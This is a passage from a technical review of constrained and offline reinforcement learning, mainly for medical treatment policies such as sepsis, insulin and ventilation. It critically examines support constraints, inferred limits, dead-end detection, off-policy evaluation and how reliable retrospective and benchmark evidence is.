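Su and colleagues compare eight families of methods by their prospects in real power systems. They speak most favourably of Lagrangian relaxation, which they describe as mature, flexible and easy to implement, though it can violate constraints. They see value in projection and safety layers for correcting actions at each step, and in shielding for enforcing hard limits, but expect all three to become difficult in large systems. They are more sceptical of Lyapunov methods and of Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. They stress that the comparison is general and that the right choice depends on the application.

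Su and colleagues' application tables list 84 studies, of which 40 use hard constraints, 43 use soft constraints, and one uses both. The table below sorts the techniques into the eight families and counts a study more than once if it combines several. Projection includes CPO, as in Su and colleagues' classification.

| Family | Studies | Hard | Soft | Main obstacle in practice, according to Su and colleagues |
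|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian relaxation | 33 | 3 | 30 | Possible violations and difficult tuning |
| Projection | 15 | 12 | 3 | Heavy computation in large systems |
| Safety layer | 9 | 9 | 0 | Correcting for many limits at once |
| Lyapunov | 8 | 8 | 0 | Finding a suitable function |
| Barrier function | 7 | 2 | 5 | Difficult tuning and excessive caution |
| Robust training | 7 | 4 | 3 | Complex training |
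| Shielding | 6 | 6 | 0 | Too many rules in large systems |
| Gaussian process | 0 | 0 | 0 | Extremely heavy computation |

Five other entries remove or clip forbidden actions directly, sometimes alongside a method in the table. The rest use techniques that do not fit any family, such as model predictive control.

Su and colleagues base these labels largely on the method, so every study with a safety layer, a shield or a Lyapunov function is labelled "hard". The only three Lagrangian studies labelled hard also use projection. The figure of 40 therefore mostly shows how many researchers chose a method that can in principle enforce a limit. One entry labelled hard, on heat balance in a multi-energy system, appears to be the study by Ceusters and colleagues, which has a tolerance of 15 per cent.

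Studies also do not label constraints as hard more often when a failure would be more severe. Constraints are hard in 12 of the 17 studies on voltage control, but in only 7 of the 16 on grid stability, where a failure can cause a widespread blackout. Stability is harder to predict one step ahead, and a filter needs an accurate prediction to correct unsafe actions reliably.

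## Learning from patient records without leaving what they cover

A filter that keeps a patient's glucose or blood pressure within limits has to predict what a dose will do. Most treatments have no trusted simulator, so the prediction, and usually the policy too, has to come from records of past patients. Those records cover only the treatments doctors chose, and an algorithm that searches them for the best treatment tends to favour the ones with the fewest records.

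### Why rare treatments look too good

Suppose the records contain 104 patients in similar condition. A hundred received the standard treatment, and 80 of them survived. The other four received an alternative whose true survival rate is 60 per cent. The chance that all four survived is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. If they did, the alternative's recorded survival rate is 100 per cent, and an algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest recorded survival rate will choose it for everyone.

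A policy for hospital patients may distinguish hundreds of conditions. With 700 conditions like this one, the algorithm would choose the worse treatment in about 90. Bad luck does not offset these errors, because if the four patients do badly by chance, the algorithm does not choose the alternative.

The error grows when treatment has several steps. Most algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected total of future rewards after treatment a in state s. Q-learning, the classic method, moves each estimate towards a target:

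y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The maximum selects the highest estimate in the next state s′, which is often too high. The error then raises the estimate for every earlier treatment that leads to s′. If a treatment has no records, the neural network extrapolates its estimate from other data. An agent that learns online could correct the estimate by trying the treatment and seeing the result, but an agent that learns only from records can't.

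In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) found this kind of drift in a sepsis treatment policy that an earlier group had trained on hospital records with DDPG, a standard algorithm. The policy's vasopressor dose exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.44 per cent of decisions, compared with 2.27 per cent for doctors. Its dose also changed by more than that amount from one step to the next in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 2.45 per cent for doctors.

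### Keeping to recorded treatments

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2019, restricts the maximum to treatments that doctors would plausibly have chosen. In the version for a fixed list of treatments, a second model estimates how often doctors choose each one in a given state. BCQ considers only treatments that are at least, say, 30 per cent as common as the most common one. In the example, the alternative is only 4 per cent as common as the standard treatment, so BCQ excludes it.

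For continuous doses, it can be simpler to add a term that rewards the policy for staying near the recorded dose, as the TD3+BC algorithm does. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* uses both TD3+BC and BCQ to set insulin doses.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues in 2020, excludes nothing but lowers the estimates for treatments that doctors seldom gave. It looks for the function Q that minimises:

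α · E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a_rec) − y)²]

Here a_rec is the treatment in the record, and E is the average over all records. The right-hand part is the ordinary error between the estimate and its target. The left-hand part is the penalty, whose weight α the designer chooses. The logarithm in the penalty is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some treatment has a much higher estimate than the recorded ones.

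With α = 0.02 and survival as the only reward, the estimate for the alternative falls from 1.00 to about 0.77, while the estimate for the standard treatment rises slightly, from 0.80 to 0.81. The algorithm therefore selects the standard treatment, which is correct. But the penalty depends on the proportion of records for each treatment, not their total number. If 10,000 patients had received the standard treatment and 400 the alternative, and all 400 had survived, CQL with the same α would still give the alternative an estimate of 0.77 and reject what looks like an excellent treatment.

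*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids evaluating unrecorded treatments by replacing the maximum in the target with a value V(s′), learned only from recorded treatments. When fitting V, it gives more weight to treatments that did better than V than to those that did worse. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, V is 0.85 in the example, between the overall survival of 0.81 and the alternative's perfect record. IQL therefore avoids unsupported estimates for untried treatments, but the four lucky patients still influence V.

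How often such policies choose treatments the records don't cover depends on what counts as covered. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, studied ICU-Sepsis, the simulated benchmark on which Zhang and Mi tested their sepsis policy. It is built from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Its designers estimated a treatment's effect in a given state only if the records contained that combination more than 20 times, as they did for about one combination in eight. For the rest, the designers had to assume an effect. By default, a rarely recorded treatment has the average effect of the well-recorded ones in the same state, but another setting makes it fatal.

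The table shows expected survival under both settings. The three learned policies come from simplified versions of the algorithms with no extra rule against rare treatments.

| Policy | Patients who receive at least one rarely recorded treatment | Survival if those treatments are fatal | Survival if they work like the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% |
| Doctors | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% |
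| BCQ | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| CQL | 3.6% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| IQL | 1.5% | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Under the default setting, choosing treatments at random appears to work as well as asking a doctor. Both settings are made up, and the true values could even be higher than those in the right-hand column if some rare treatments are unusually good. Alif and colleagues compared pairs of policies in which at least one policy used rare treatments. Without further assumptions, they could tell from the well-recorded data which policy was better in only 6.6 per cent of pairs.

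Nearly half of the doctors' own patients received at least one treatment that was rare for their condition. A policy that imitated doctors faithfully would therefore often choose treatments with too few similar cases in the records to judge the result, so imitating doctors does not guarantee staying within the data.

### Limits on data and limits on harm

*Data support* means the situations and actions that the records contain often enough to judge their effects. A support constraint keeps the policy there. A safety constraint keeps the patient from harm. If n(s, a) is the number of times treatment a appears in state s, N is the minimum number needed, and h is positive when the next state s′ breaks a medical limit, the two constraints are:

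support: n(s, a) ≥ N

safety: h(s′) ≤ 0

Whether patient records cover a treatment is a separate question from whether it is safe. In the records that Festor and colleagues studied, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, so the data cover that choice well, whether or not it was safe. A newly approved drug doesn't appear in old records, but it may be safer than the drugs it replaces.

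The safety constraint still needs data support, because applying it requires predicting the next state, s′. Yan and colleagues trained one sepsis policy with limits on oxygen saturation and urine output but with nothing to keep it near the data. In their simulation, the policy reduced the number of unsafe readings. But its choices almost never matched the doctors', and it changed vasopressor doses about 12 times as sharply as ordinary care did, and fluid doses about 76 times as sharply. The simulation had no comparable patients from whom to predict the effects of such large changes, so the reduction in unsafe readings is very weak evidence that the policy is safe.

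### Is it safe to stay close to clinicians?

Researchers often treat closeness to clinicians as a form of safety. Yan and colleagues, for example, argue that staying within the data implicitly aligns a policy with accepted medical practice and makes it more trustworthy. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. The care in the records was safe.
2. The records contain the reasons for each treatment, so patients who look alike in them can safely receive the same treatment.
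3. A course made up of individually safe treatments is itself safe.

If all three are true, a policy that stays close to clinicians is safe.

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, argue that methods which stay close to recorded behaviour also tend to repeat its mistakes. Among septic patients, around the time their model first flagged a high risk of death, the treatments doctors gave had clearly lower estimated value than the best five of the 25 available, even for patients who survived.

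This suggests poor care but does not prove it, because the estimates come from the same records, in which the sickest patients receive different treatment. The records alone also cannot prove that past care was safe. One could instead argue only that the policy will be about as safe as ordinary care, which would be good enough for many purposes. This weaker argument does not depend on the first premise, but it still depends on the other two.

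**Unrecorded reasons.** Suppose 100 septic patients have identical records, but 50 of them have signs of heart failure that doctors notice and don't write down. Doctors give a large volume of fluid to the 50 without heart failure, and 90 per cent of them survive. They give a small volume to the other 50, and 70 per cent of them survive. Overall survival is 80 per cent.

Large volumes look better in the records, so a policy that maximises survival gives them to everyone. If a large volume cuts survival in heart failure to 50 per cent, overall survival falls to 70 per cent. BCQ, CQL and IQL would all allow this policy, because the records contain 50 examples of each treatment. Copying only the doctors' proportions would also do harm. A policy that chooses between the volumes at random with equal probability matches how often the doctors gave each treatment, but not which patients received it.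 If patients without heart failure have 80 per cent survival with a small volume, this policy achieves 72.5 per cent survival overall.

More records of the same kind would not help. Zhao argues more generally that CQL and IQL reduce extrapolation but cannot recover causal effects that the data do not identify, and that their conservatism does not guarantee clinical safety. Some of the missing information is in the records, however. Fang and colleagues found that doctors gave different vasopressor doses to patients in the same current state, and they attribute this to the patients' earlier history. A policy with memory can use that history, but not anything the doctor saw and did not record.

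A model can also fit the records well and still make medically wrong choices. In a conference paper for the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), Ren and Liao report that a model trained on records lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to resuscitation guidelines.

A policy can choose a treatment that is common in the records at every step and still produce a dangerous course of treatment that the records barely cover. Suppose doctors give a litre of fluid in one four-hour period out of five. A policy that looks only at current blood pressure might give a litre in every period, or six litres a day. If doctors decided each period independently, they would give that much about once in 15,625 patient-days. In practice it would probably be even rarer, because doctors notice how much fluid a patient has already had.

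Yan and colleagues' main criticism of CQL is that it discourages unusual treatments but does not stop a series of ordinary treatments from leading to unusual patient states. When they simulated a policy trained with CQL, many of the resulting states lay outside the recorded ones. They therefore restrict states as well as treatments. This can work for the fluid example because their description of the patient includes the total fluid received so far, so six litres in a day would show up as an unusual state. Without that total, the restriction would miss the danger.

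Yan and colleagues also argue that doctors tend to make safe individual decisions without planning the best long-term course, so a policy could improve on their care by arranging familiar treatments better. But the records don't show how well a new arrangement would work, so pursuing this improvement brings the danger that Yan and colleagues warn about.

Keeping a learned policy close to clinicians' decisions protects against greatly overestimating an untried treatment, but it does not replace medical limits.

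### Adding explicit medical limits

There seems to be no published count of how many healthcare studies use explicit constraints. Zhao's review is deliberately selective. *SAFE_DTx*, a framework for software that delivers treatment, cites a review in which some systems had simple safeguards, such as time limits, but gives no number. Fang and colleagues list ten earlier studies on sepsis, ventilation, sedation and anaesthesia and write that none dealt with excessive or abruptly changing doses. Su and colleagues list 84 power-system studies, but they chose them for using safe reinforcement learning, so the list can't be used to compare how common constraints are in the two fields.

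Keeping a policy near the data can also enforce a medical limit. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* describes a policy for dosing two anaesthetic drugs. Without constraints, offline learning broke hard dosing limits in 4.2 per cent of cases. Adding the CQL penalty removed nearly all violations, presumably because doctors had seldom broken those limits themselves. The researchers still added a projection step to correct any dose that exceeded a limit, similar to the run-time filter Zhang and Mi used for sepsis.

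The system also gives no recommendation 7.3 per cent of the time, leaving the decision to the clinician. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of work on heart pumps and similar devices, recommends that policies abstain whenever a case falls outside the data, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this advice in that field. Abstaining makes sense where a clinician is available, but it leaves the clinician to handle the hardest cases without the program's help.

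Yan and colleagues' method, *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning*, uses both kinds of constraint. The data are 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour periods. The program takes 13 patient features as input and chooses a volume of fluid and a vasopressor dose. The reward is higher when the patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, is lower.

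The support constraint uses what Yan and colleagues call a guardian, which estimates how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and treatment. The guardian sets a threshold so that a small, chosen share of the recorded combinations falls below it. Each step whose combination falls below the threshold counts as 1, and the policy must keep the expected discounted total within a bound. The safety constraint works the same way, but counts readings that break the limits on oxygen saturation and urine output.

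Yan and colleagues prove that with enough data a policy of this kind will probably stay within the supported region. However, the proof is for a different guardian, based on polynomials, that was too slow to use on the full data set. Even a perfect guardian would guarantee only that the records cover the policy's decisions.

Yan and colleagues estimate that their policy would cut mortality by 78 per cent, from 6.32 per cent under ordinary care to 1.38 per cent. This estimate comes from simulation, and no patient received the new treatment. Each simulation started from a real patient's state, the policy chose the treatments, and the researchers predicted each next state from the most similar past cases. The mortality estimate is the share of simulated patients who died before the simulation ended.

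The policy had also trained on a simulator of this kind, so it could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, which the test would then count as lives saved. Any unrecorded reasons for treatment would bias the simulator's predictions. If doctors gave less vasopressor to patients who showed signs of recovery that the records missed, the simulator will predict that giving less leads to recovery. The 78 per cent figure shows that the algorithm solved the problem it was given, but it is weak evidence of how many patients would live. Estimates from records have further weaknesses that depend on the evaluation method.

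The separate effects of the two constraints are less clear than the headline result suggests. With the guardian but no explicit medical limits, a similar algorithm reached an estimated mortality of 2.32 per cent, so most of the fall did not require those limits. Adding the guardian to CQL slightly increased estimated mortality, from 4.86 to 5.53 per cent, yet Yan and colleagues write that the guardian improved performance whichever algorithm they used. It did improve agreement with doctors, and the lower estimate for CQL alone may be unreliable because that policy went outside the data.

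### Inferring limits from doctors' decisions

Someone had to choose the thresholds for oxygen and urine. Fang and colleagues instead try to infer the limits from what doctors avoid. Their method, the Constraint Transformer, uses a neural network that processes whole sequences, so it can take the patient's history into account.

The method needs examples of both good and bad treatment, but hospital records do not label treatments as forbidden, so Fang and colleagues generate the bad examples. They train a model to imitate doctors and predict how patients respond, given a target for total reward. They then set the target unrealistically high, which leads the model to produce courses of treatment that doctors would not have given. Fang and colleagues count these as violations.

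A second network assigns a cost C to each course. Training adjusts this network to increase:

E[log C(generated course)] − E[log C(recorded course)]

The network learns to assign a high cost to the generated treatment courses and a low cost to the doctors' courses. It also learns how much weight to give each step, to identify the decisions that mattered most. A constrained algorithm then learns a treatment policy that keeps the expected total cost within a bound.

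The resulting policy never gave more than 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, and it never changed the dose by more than that. Fang and colleagues compared it with a policy trained on a simple handwritten cost, which assigned a cost of 1 whenever the policy gave more than 1 microgram of vasopressor or more than two litres of fluid in four hours. That policy gave practically no vasopressor. A run-time cap at 1 microgram would not have affected lower doses, so the problem came from using the limit as a training cost.

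The highest dose in Fang and colleagues' policy was 0.11 micrograms, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range they call typical, although they say the policy is not overly conservative. Patients in severe shock may need several times as much. The policy avoids excessive doses, but it may do so by undertreating the sickest patients.

They also measured how close each policy came to an ideal one. They selected equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, took the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's, and rated the policy higher if more of that half survived. The new policy scored 60.0 per cent and the earlier DDPG policy 51.2 per cent. But the new algorithm scored 58.9 per cent without any constraint, so the inferred limits added only about one point, which is less than the variation between runs. The measure also favours low doses, because a policy that gives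 little vasopressor most closely matches doctors' doses for mildly ill patients, most of whom survive.

The inferred cost rises with mortality, organ failure and lactate. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the cost reflects treatment quality, but it could equally reflect how sick the patient is. They acknowledge that the method assumes doctors behave optimally, which is often untrue. The method learns to penalise the difference between doctors' behaviour and reward-seeking behaviour. If doctors regularly make a harmful choice, the method will give it a low cost, so in this respect the inferred limit works more like a support constraint than a medical one.

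### Dead ends

Recognising a terrible treatment may take less data than finding the best one. Fatemi and colleagues built their method on this idea. They define a *medical dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and try to identify treatments that lead to such states.

They give the program a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best achievable value after treatment a in state s, written Q_D(s, a), is then minus the lowest possible probability of death. If Q_D is −0.8, the patient has at least an 80 per cent chance of dying even with perfect treatment from then on. The method limits how often a policy π may choose the treatment:

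π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A treatment with a value of −0.8 may be chosen at most 20 per cent of the time. This rule is odd for the sickest patients. If only two treatments are available and each carries at least a 70 per cent risk, each may be chosen at most 30 per cent of the time, so the rule allows no treatment for at least 40 per cent of the time.

The values are more useful as warnings. Fatemi and colleagues trained the system on MIMIC-III records of septic patients and used a second network, which estimates the chance of recovery, as a check. Twenty-four hours before death, the system flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients who later died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. The strictest flag begins at an estimated risk of 25 per cent, and they warn against assuming that a flagged patient is beyond help. They had not tested the system at another hospital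 or asked clinicians to review its warnings.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method by estimating the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average. This allows earlier warnings when the worst outcomes look bad.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care*, apply dead ends to a common dilemma in sepsis care, where patients need antimicrobial drugs but some of these drugs damage the kidneys. For each drug, the system predicts the risk of eight final outcomes, including death, dialysis and septic shock. It learns separate values for benefit and harm, so a clinician can see whether it advises against a drug because it is unlikely to work or because it is dangerous. It also issues a warning when the patient's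 condition crosses a safety threshold. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists BCQ, CQL and IQL among its algorithms.

Kim and colleagues report areas under the curve of 0.852 for death in intensive care, 0.923 for dialysis and 0.843 for septic shock. Each figure is the probability that the system assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 would be chance. The predictions are good, but they don't show whether another drug would have prevented the need for dialysis. If doctors kept the most toxic drugs for the most dangerous infections, a system could predict outcomes very well and still attribute the effects of the infection to the drug.

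### Small steps in ventilation

A much simpler restriction limits how far a policy can move from the current treatment. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used it for patients with severe COVID-19 on mechanical ventilators. Their data covered 1,118 admissions to Dutch intensive-care units. Each hour, the policy chose a range for the oxygen concentration and a range for the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. For a patient already on a ventilator, it could move each setting up or down by at most one range.

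This rule prevents sudden jumps without needing a model of the patient or an estimate of data support. But small steps add up here too, because the policy can go from the lowest of the four pressure ranges to the highest in three hours. The rule can also block a large change that a rapidly deteriorating patient needs, and Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that it may exclude better but riskier actions.

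Limiting the steps also does not ensure that the policy is heading in the right direction. Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models and evaluated each with and without the restriction. Of the 17,182 policies that initially scored well, 44 per cent did poorly when the researchers changed the balance between short-term goals, such as oxygenation, and final outcomes, such as survival. One model with excellent scores was biased against a particular combination of high pressure and high oxygen, and the researchers discovered this only by inspecting its decisions.

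## How constraint handling is tested on records, in simulators and in the field

Most medical researchers test policies on old hospital records, as Roggeveen and colleagues did with their ventilation policies. This technique, called *off-policy evaluation*, uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. Energy researchers more often run the policy in a simulator, and a few have let a policy control real equipment.

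### Estimating a policy's effects from records

Off-policy evaluation can estimate a policy's expected constraint cost as well as its expected reward. The formulas are the same, except that they sum constraint costs instead of rewards.

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would also have chosen. If π_b describes how doctors chose treatments and π is the new policy, each patient's total reward or cost G gets the weight:

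w = product over all steps of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimate is the average of w·G over all patients. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 75 of 100 similar patients and drug B to the other 25. Sixty of the patients on A survived, and 15 of those on B did. The new policy gives B to everyone, so each patient on A has a weight of 0 and each patient on B a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. The estimated survival rate is 15 × 4 / 100, or 60 per cent.

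The weights become extreme when there are many decisions. Treatment decisions made every four hours for three days add up to 18. If doctors have an 80 per cent chance of choosing the new policy's treatment each time, only 1.8 per cent of patients match the policy throughout. A database of 20,000 patients then contains about 360 useful ones, each with a weight of about 56. If doctors agree with the policy only half the time, fewer than one patient in 260,000 matches.

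This is a serious problem for safety limits, because the violations that matter most are rare. If the new policy would cause a dangerous event in one patient in 1,000, there is a 70 per cent chance that none of the 360 matching patients had one. The most likely estimate of the constraint cost is therefore zero. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased, and the estimate is still zero if no matching patient had an event.

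*Fitted Q-evaluation*, which Frost and colleagues used, instead trains a network to predict the total that will follow each treatment. The network's target is:

y = r + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) over the treatments a′ that π would choose)

For the next state, fitted Q-evaluation uses the estimate for the action the new policy would choose, whereas Q-learning uses the highest estimate. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction for patients at the start of treatment. Because fitted Q-evaluation uses every record, its results vary less, but they are wrong if the network fits the data badly. Yan and colleagues take a related approach by simulating septic patients.

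A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with weighted records. For a single decision, it averages the following over all patients:

Q(s, π) + w · (G − Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, π) is the predicted outcome under the new policy. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 70 per cent survival on drug B. That would mean 17.5 survivors among the 25 patients who received B, but 15 survived. The correction is 4 × (15 − 17.5) / 100 = −0.10, which lowers the estimate from 70 to 60 per cent. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is still right.

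All these methods assume that the records contain the treatments the new policy would choose and the reasons doctors chose them. They also assume that the records correctly describe what happened and in what order, and that future patients and care will resemble those in the records. If doctors gave drug B mainly to patients who looked worse at the bedside, and the records omit this, all the estimators could agree on 60 per cent and all be too low. Zhao therefore recommends treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic check rather than a reason to ignore their shared assumptions. He also recommends that studies report several estimators, their uncertainty, and the effective sample size, which in the example above is 360 rather than 20,000.

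### Grouping records into blocks of time

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most algorithms are designed for evenly spaced steps. Researchers usually divide each stay into equal blocks and average the measurements and treatments within each one. Of the 50 clinical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data to regular intervals, and only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing. Forty-five of the 50 studies evaluated their policies on records alone, two used a simulator, and three ran prospective trials in people.

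Averaging readings over a block of time can hide the events that a safety limit is meant to prevent. Glucose readings of 50, 110, 130 and 150 mg/dL average 110, which is close to ideal, even though 50 is dangerously low. Blocks can also reverse cause and effect. Careful researchers pair each block's treatment with the previous block's readings, to avoid explaining a treatment by readings taken after it. Suppose a patient's glucose reaches 250 at 9.10 and a nurse responds by raising the insulin rate at 9.24. With four-hour blocks starting at 8.00, the higher rate is paired with the normal glucose between 4.00 and 8.00. The reading of 250 that prompted the increase falls in the later block, so it looks like a result of the extra insulin.

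Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time blocks reverses the order of a blood glucose reading and the reaction to it. They used data on 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records. They found about 41,000 pairs in which a high reading was followed by an increase in insulin, or a low reading by a decrease or a stop. Staff typically reacted to a high reading within 14 minutes and to a low one within eight, so the reading and the reaction usually fell in the same block. Grouping reversed their order in more than 70 per cent of pairs, and did so more often with wider blocks.

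To find out whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues modified the diabetes simulator so that the time between decisions varied randomly from ten minutes to two hours. They generated the training records with a policy trained to 70 to 80 per cent of its best performance, which represented a competent but imperfect clinician. They then made several versions of these records and trained three algorithms on each: simple imitation, IQL and CQL. They repeated each training run 50 times and tested the results on six virtual patients who were not in the training records.

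| Training records | IQL and CQL policies in the simulator | Fitted Q-evaluation on the same records |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Clearly better than the stand-in clinician | Fairly accurate |
| A decision every ten minutes | Only IQL better, and only modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | Neither better | Much too optimistic |
| Four-hour blocks | Both worse | Much too optimistic |

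Policies trained on records grouped into four-hour blocks performed up to 60 per cent worse than those trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation nevertheless predicted that the policies trained on blocks would achieve 1.5 to 3 times the return of the stand-in clinician. Based on these estimates, a research team with only the grouped records would have had good reason to propose a clinical trial of a policy worse than existing care.

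The evaluation failed because it used the same distorted records as the training. If a treatment wrongly appears to work in the records, the algorithm learns to choose it and the evaluation gives that choice a high score. The distortion reduced safety as well as average performance. Only policies trained on the original timing consistently increased the time in the healthy range and reduced the share of runs that ended early because of extreme glucose levels. When the imitation algorithm was trained on blocks, nearly all its runs ended early for this reason.

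Recording a decision every ten minutes avoided the averaging, and the evaluation stayed fairly accurate, but the policies still did worse. They had been trained as if the dose could be corrected every ten minutes, while in the irregular version of the simulator a dose could stay in effect for two hours. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original intervals and discounting by elapsed time, so that a reward arriving after Δt minutes gets the same discount regardless of how many decisions fall in between.

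The size of the effect may differ in real hospitals. The simulated intervals did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas nurses check deteriorating patients more often. The virtual patients also provide far fewer measurements than real ones. Frost and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also did not test algorithms that learn a model of the patient. Still, four-hour blocks are standard in sepsis research. The AI Clinician and the systems of Fatemi, Fang, Yan and their respective colleagues all used them, so their estimates may contain the same kind of error.

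### What a clinical benchmark can prove

Anyone can run any policy in a benchmark built from records and count the survivors. Although this appears to avoid off-policy evaluation, the count can depend on what the designers assumed about rare treatments. In ICU-Sepsis, the count differs between the default and fatal settings, and Alif and colleagues propose reporting both results as the ends of a range.

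The fatal setting gives the lowest survival rate that any assumption could produce. The default gives the highest rate as long as rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones. Under that condition, one policy certainly beats another if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Alif and colleagues tested this rule in a sepsis simulator in which they knew every treatment's true effect. It settled 152,237 comparisons, all correctly.

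On ICU-Sepsis, the rule settles less than half of the comparisons in which at least one policy uses rare treatments. It settles 46.3 per cent if rare treatments have no hidden benefit, 24.9 per cent if they may have a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit, and 6.6 per cent with no assumption. In that last case, the survival rate under the doctors' treatment could be anywhere from 41.6 to 89.2 per cent. The best policy that uses only common treatments reaches 87.5 per cent, which is within that range, so the benchmark cannot prove that any policy is better than the doctors.

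Even these results assume that the benchmark correctly represents the effects of common treatments. When Alif and colleagues estimated those effects from simulated records, as the designers of a real benchmark must, 10.6 per cent of the settled comparisons were wrong. This rose to 43.7 per cent when they also left out whether each patient had diabetes. Adding statistically valid margins for the estimation error made the ranges too wide to settle any comparison.

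The benchmark is also a poor test of constraints that keep a policy near the data, because the designers' assumption about rare treatments decides the result. Under the default setting, a rare treatment is exactly as good as a random choice among the common ones, so a policy loses nothing by leaving the data. Under the fatal setting, a policy can never gain by leaving the data. This problem affects the result for Zhang and Mi's sepsis policy, which had a 78.4 per cent survival rate on ICU-Sepsis, compared with the 78.0 per cent that Alif and colleagues report for choosing treatments at random. Zhang and Mi's finding that a filter greatly reduced rule-breaking is more reliable, since it depends mainly on which treatments the program chose.

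### Levels of evidence

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024), Otten, Jagesar and colleagues screened 1,033 articles published up to March 2022 and reviewed 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers on intensive care. Thirty of these described prototypes or models, and six were validation studies. Every study reported that its program outperformed clinicians on retrospective data, and none tested its program prospectively. Otten and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all the articles, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated their programs, and found no study that demonstrated better outcomes for patients.

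The programs are probably not all better than intensive-care doctors. Researchers may not publish failures, but a test that every published program passes is also little help in choosing between them.

Zhao tries to define what should come before and after such a test, using six levels of evidence. The higher levels depend on the lower ones and do not replace them.

| Level | What researchers need to find out | Typical evidence |
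|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the mathematical problem match the clinical one? | Clinicians' review of the states, actions, time steps and rewards |
| 2. Identification | Can old records answer the question? | Checks for rare treatments, unrecorded reasons and missing data |
| 3. Estimation | Does the policy seem better than current care? | Several off-policy estimators, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
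| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Different patient groups, reward weights and treatment effects |
| 5. Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | Silent trials, randomized trials, controlled introduction |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does it keep working? | Monitoring, repeated review, rules for withdrawing it |

The order of the levels matters because the length of a time step is chosen at the first level, and in the diabetes simulator a bad choice made the estimates at the third level worthless. According to Zhao, the first level also includes deciding, before anyone trains a policy, which safety rules may never be broken.

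At the fifth level, Zhao recommends moving gradually from simulation and validation elsewhere to silent deployment, then to limited advice for clinicians and finally to a controlled trial. In a silent deployment, the program receives live data but nobody acts on its recommendations. This is a good test of limits on actions, because researchers can count how often the program proposes a forbidden dose without exposing anyone to it. It is a much weaker test of limits on a patient's condition, because if the program recommends less insulin and the nurse gives the usual amount, researchers can't observe the effect of the smaller dose.

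Once clinicians see the recommendations, they may accept, change, delay or ignore them. Zhao points out that the trial then tests the program and the clinicians together. A low rate of harm may mean that the program is safe or that clinicians caught its mistakes, so a trial should record every override.

### Three trials in people

None of the three prospective trials that Frost and colleagues found took place in intensive care, where much of the best-known research is. The most relevant one for drug dosing is *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), by Guangyu Wang and colleagues, whose system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The researchers tested the system in stages, much as Zhao recommends. They started with simulation, then had experts who didn't know the source of each dose compare the system's doses with those of junior and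 mid-level doctors, and finally ran a small feasibility trial.

Sixteen patients took part, and there was no control group. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

This is encouraging, but 16 patients are too few to show that severe hypoglycaemia is rare. Even if each patient had a 17 per cent risk of it, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. "Severe" usually means that the patient needs another person's help, so it excludes milder readings below 70 mg/dL. The fall in average glucose is hard to attribute to the program because glucose often improves in hospital with regular meals and supervised treatment.

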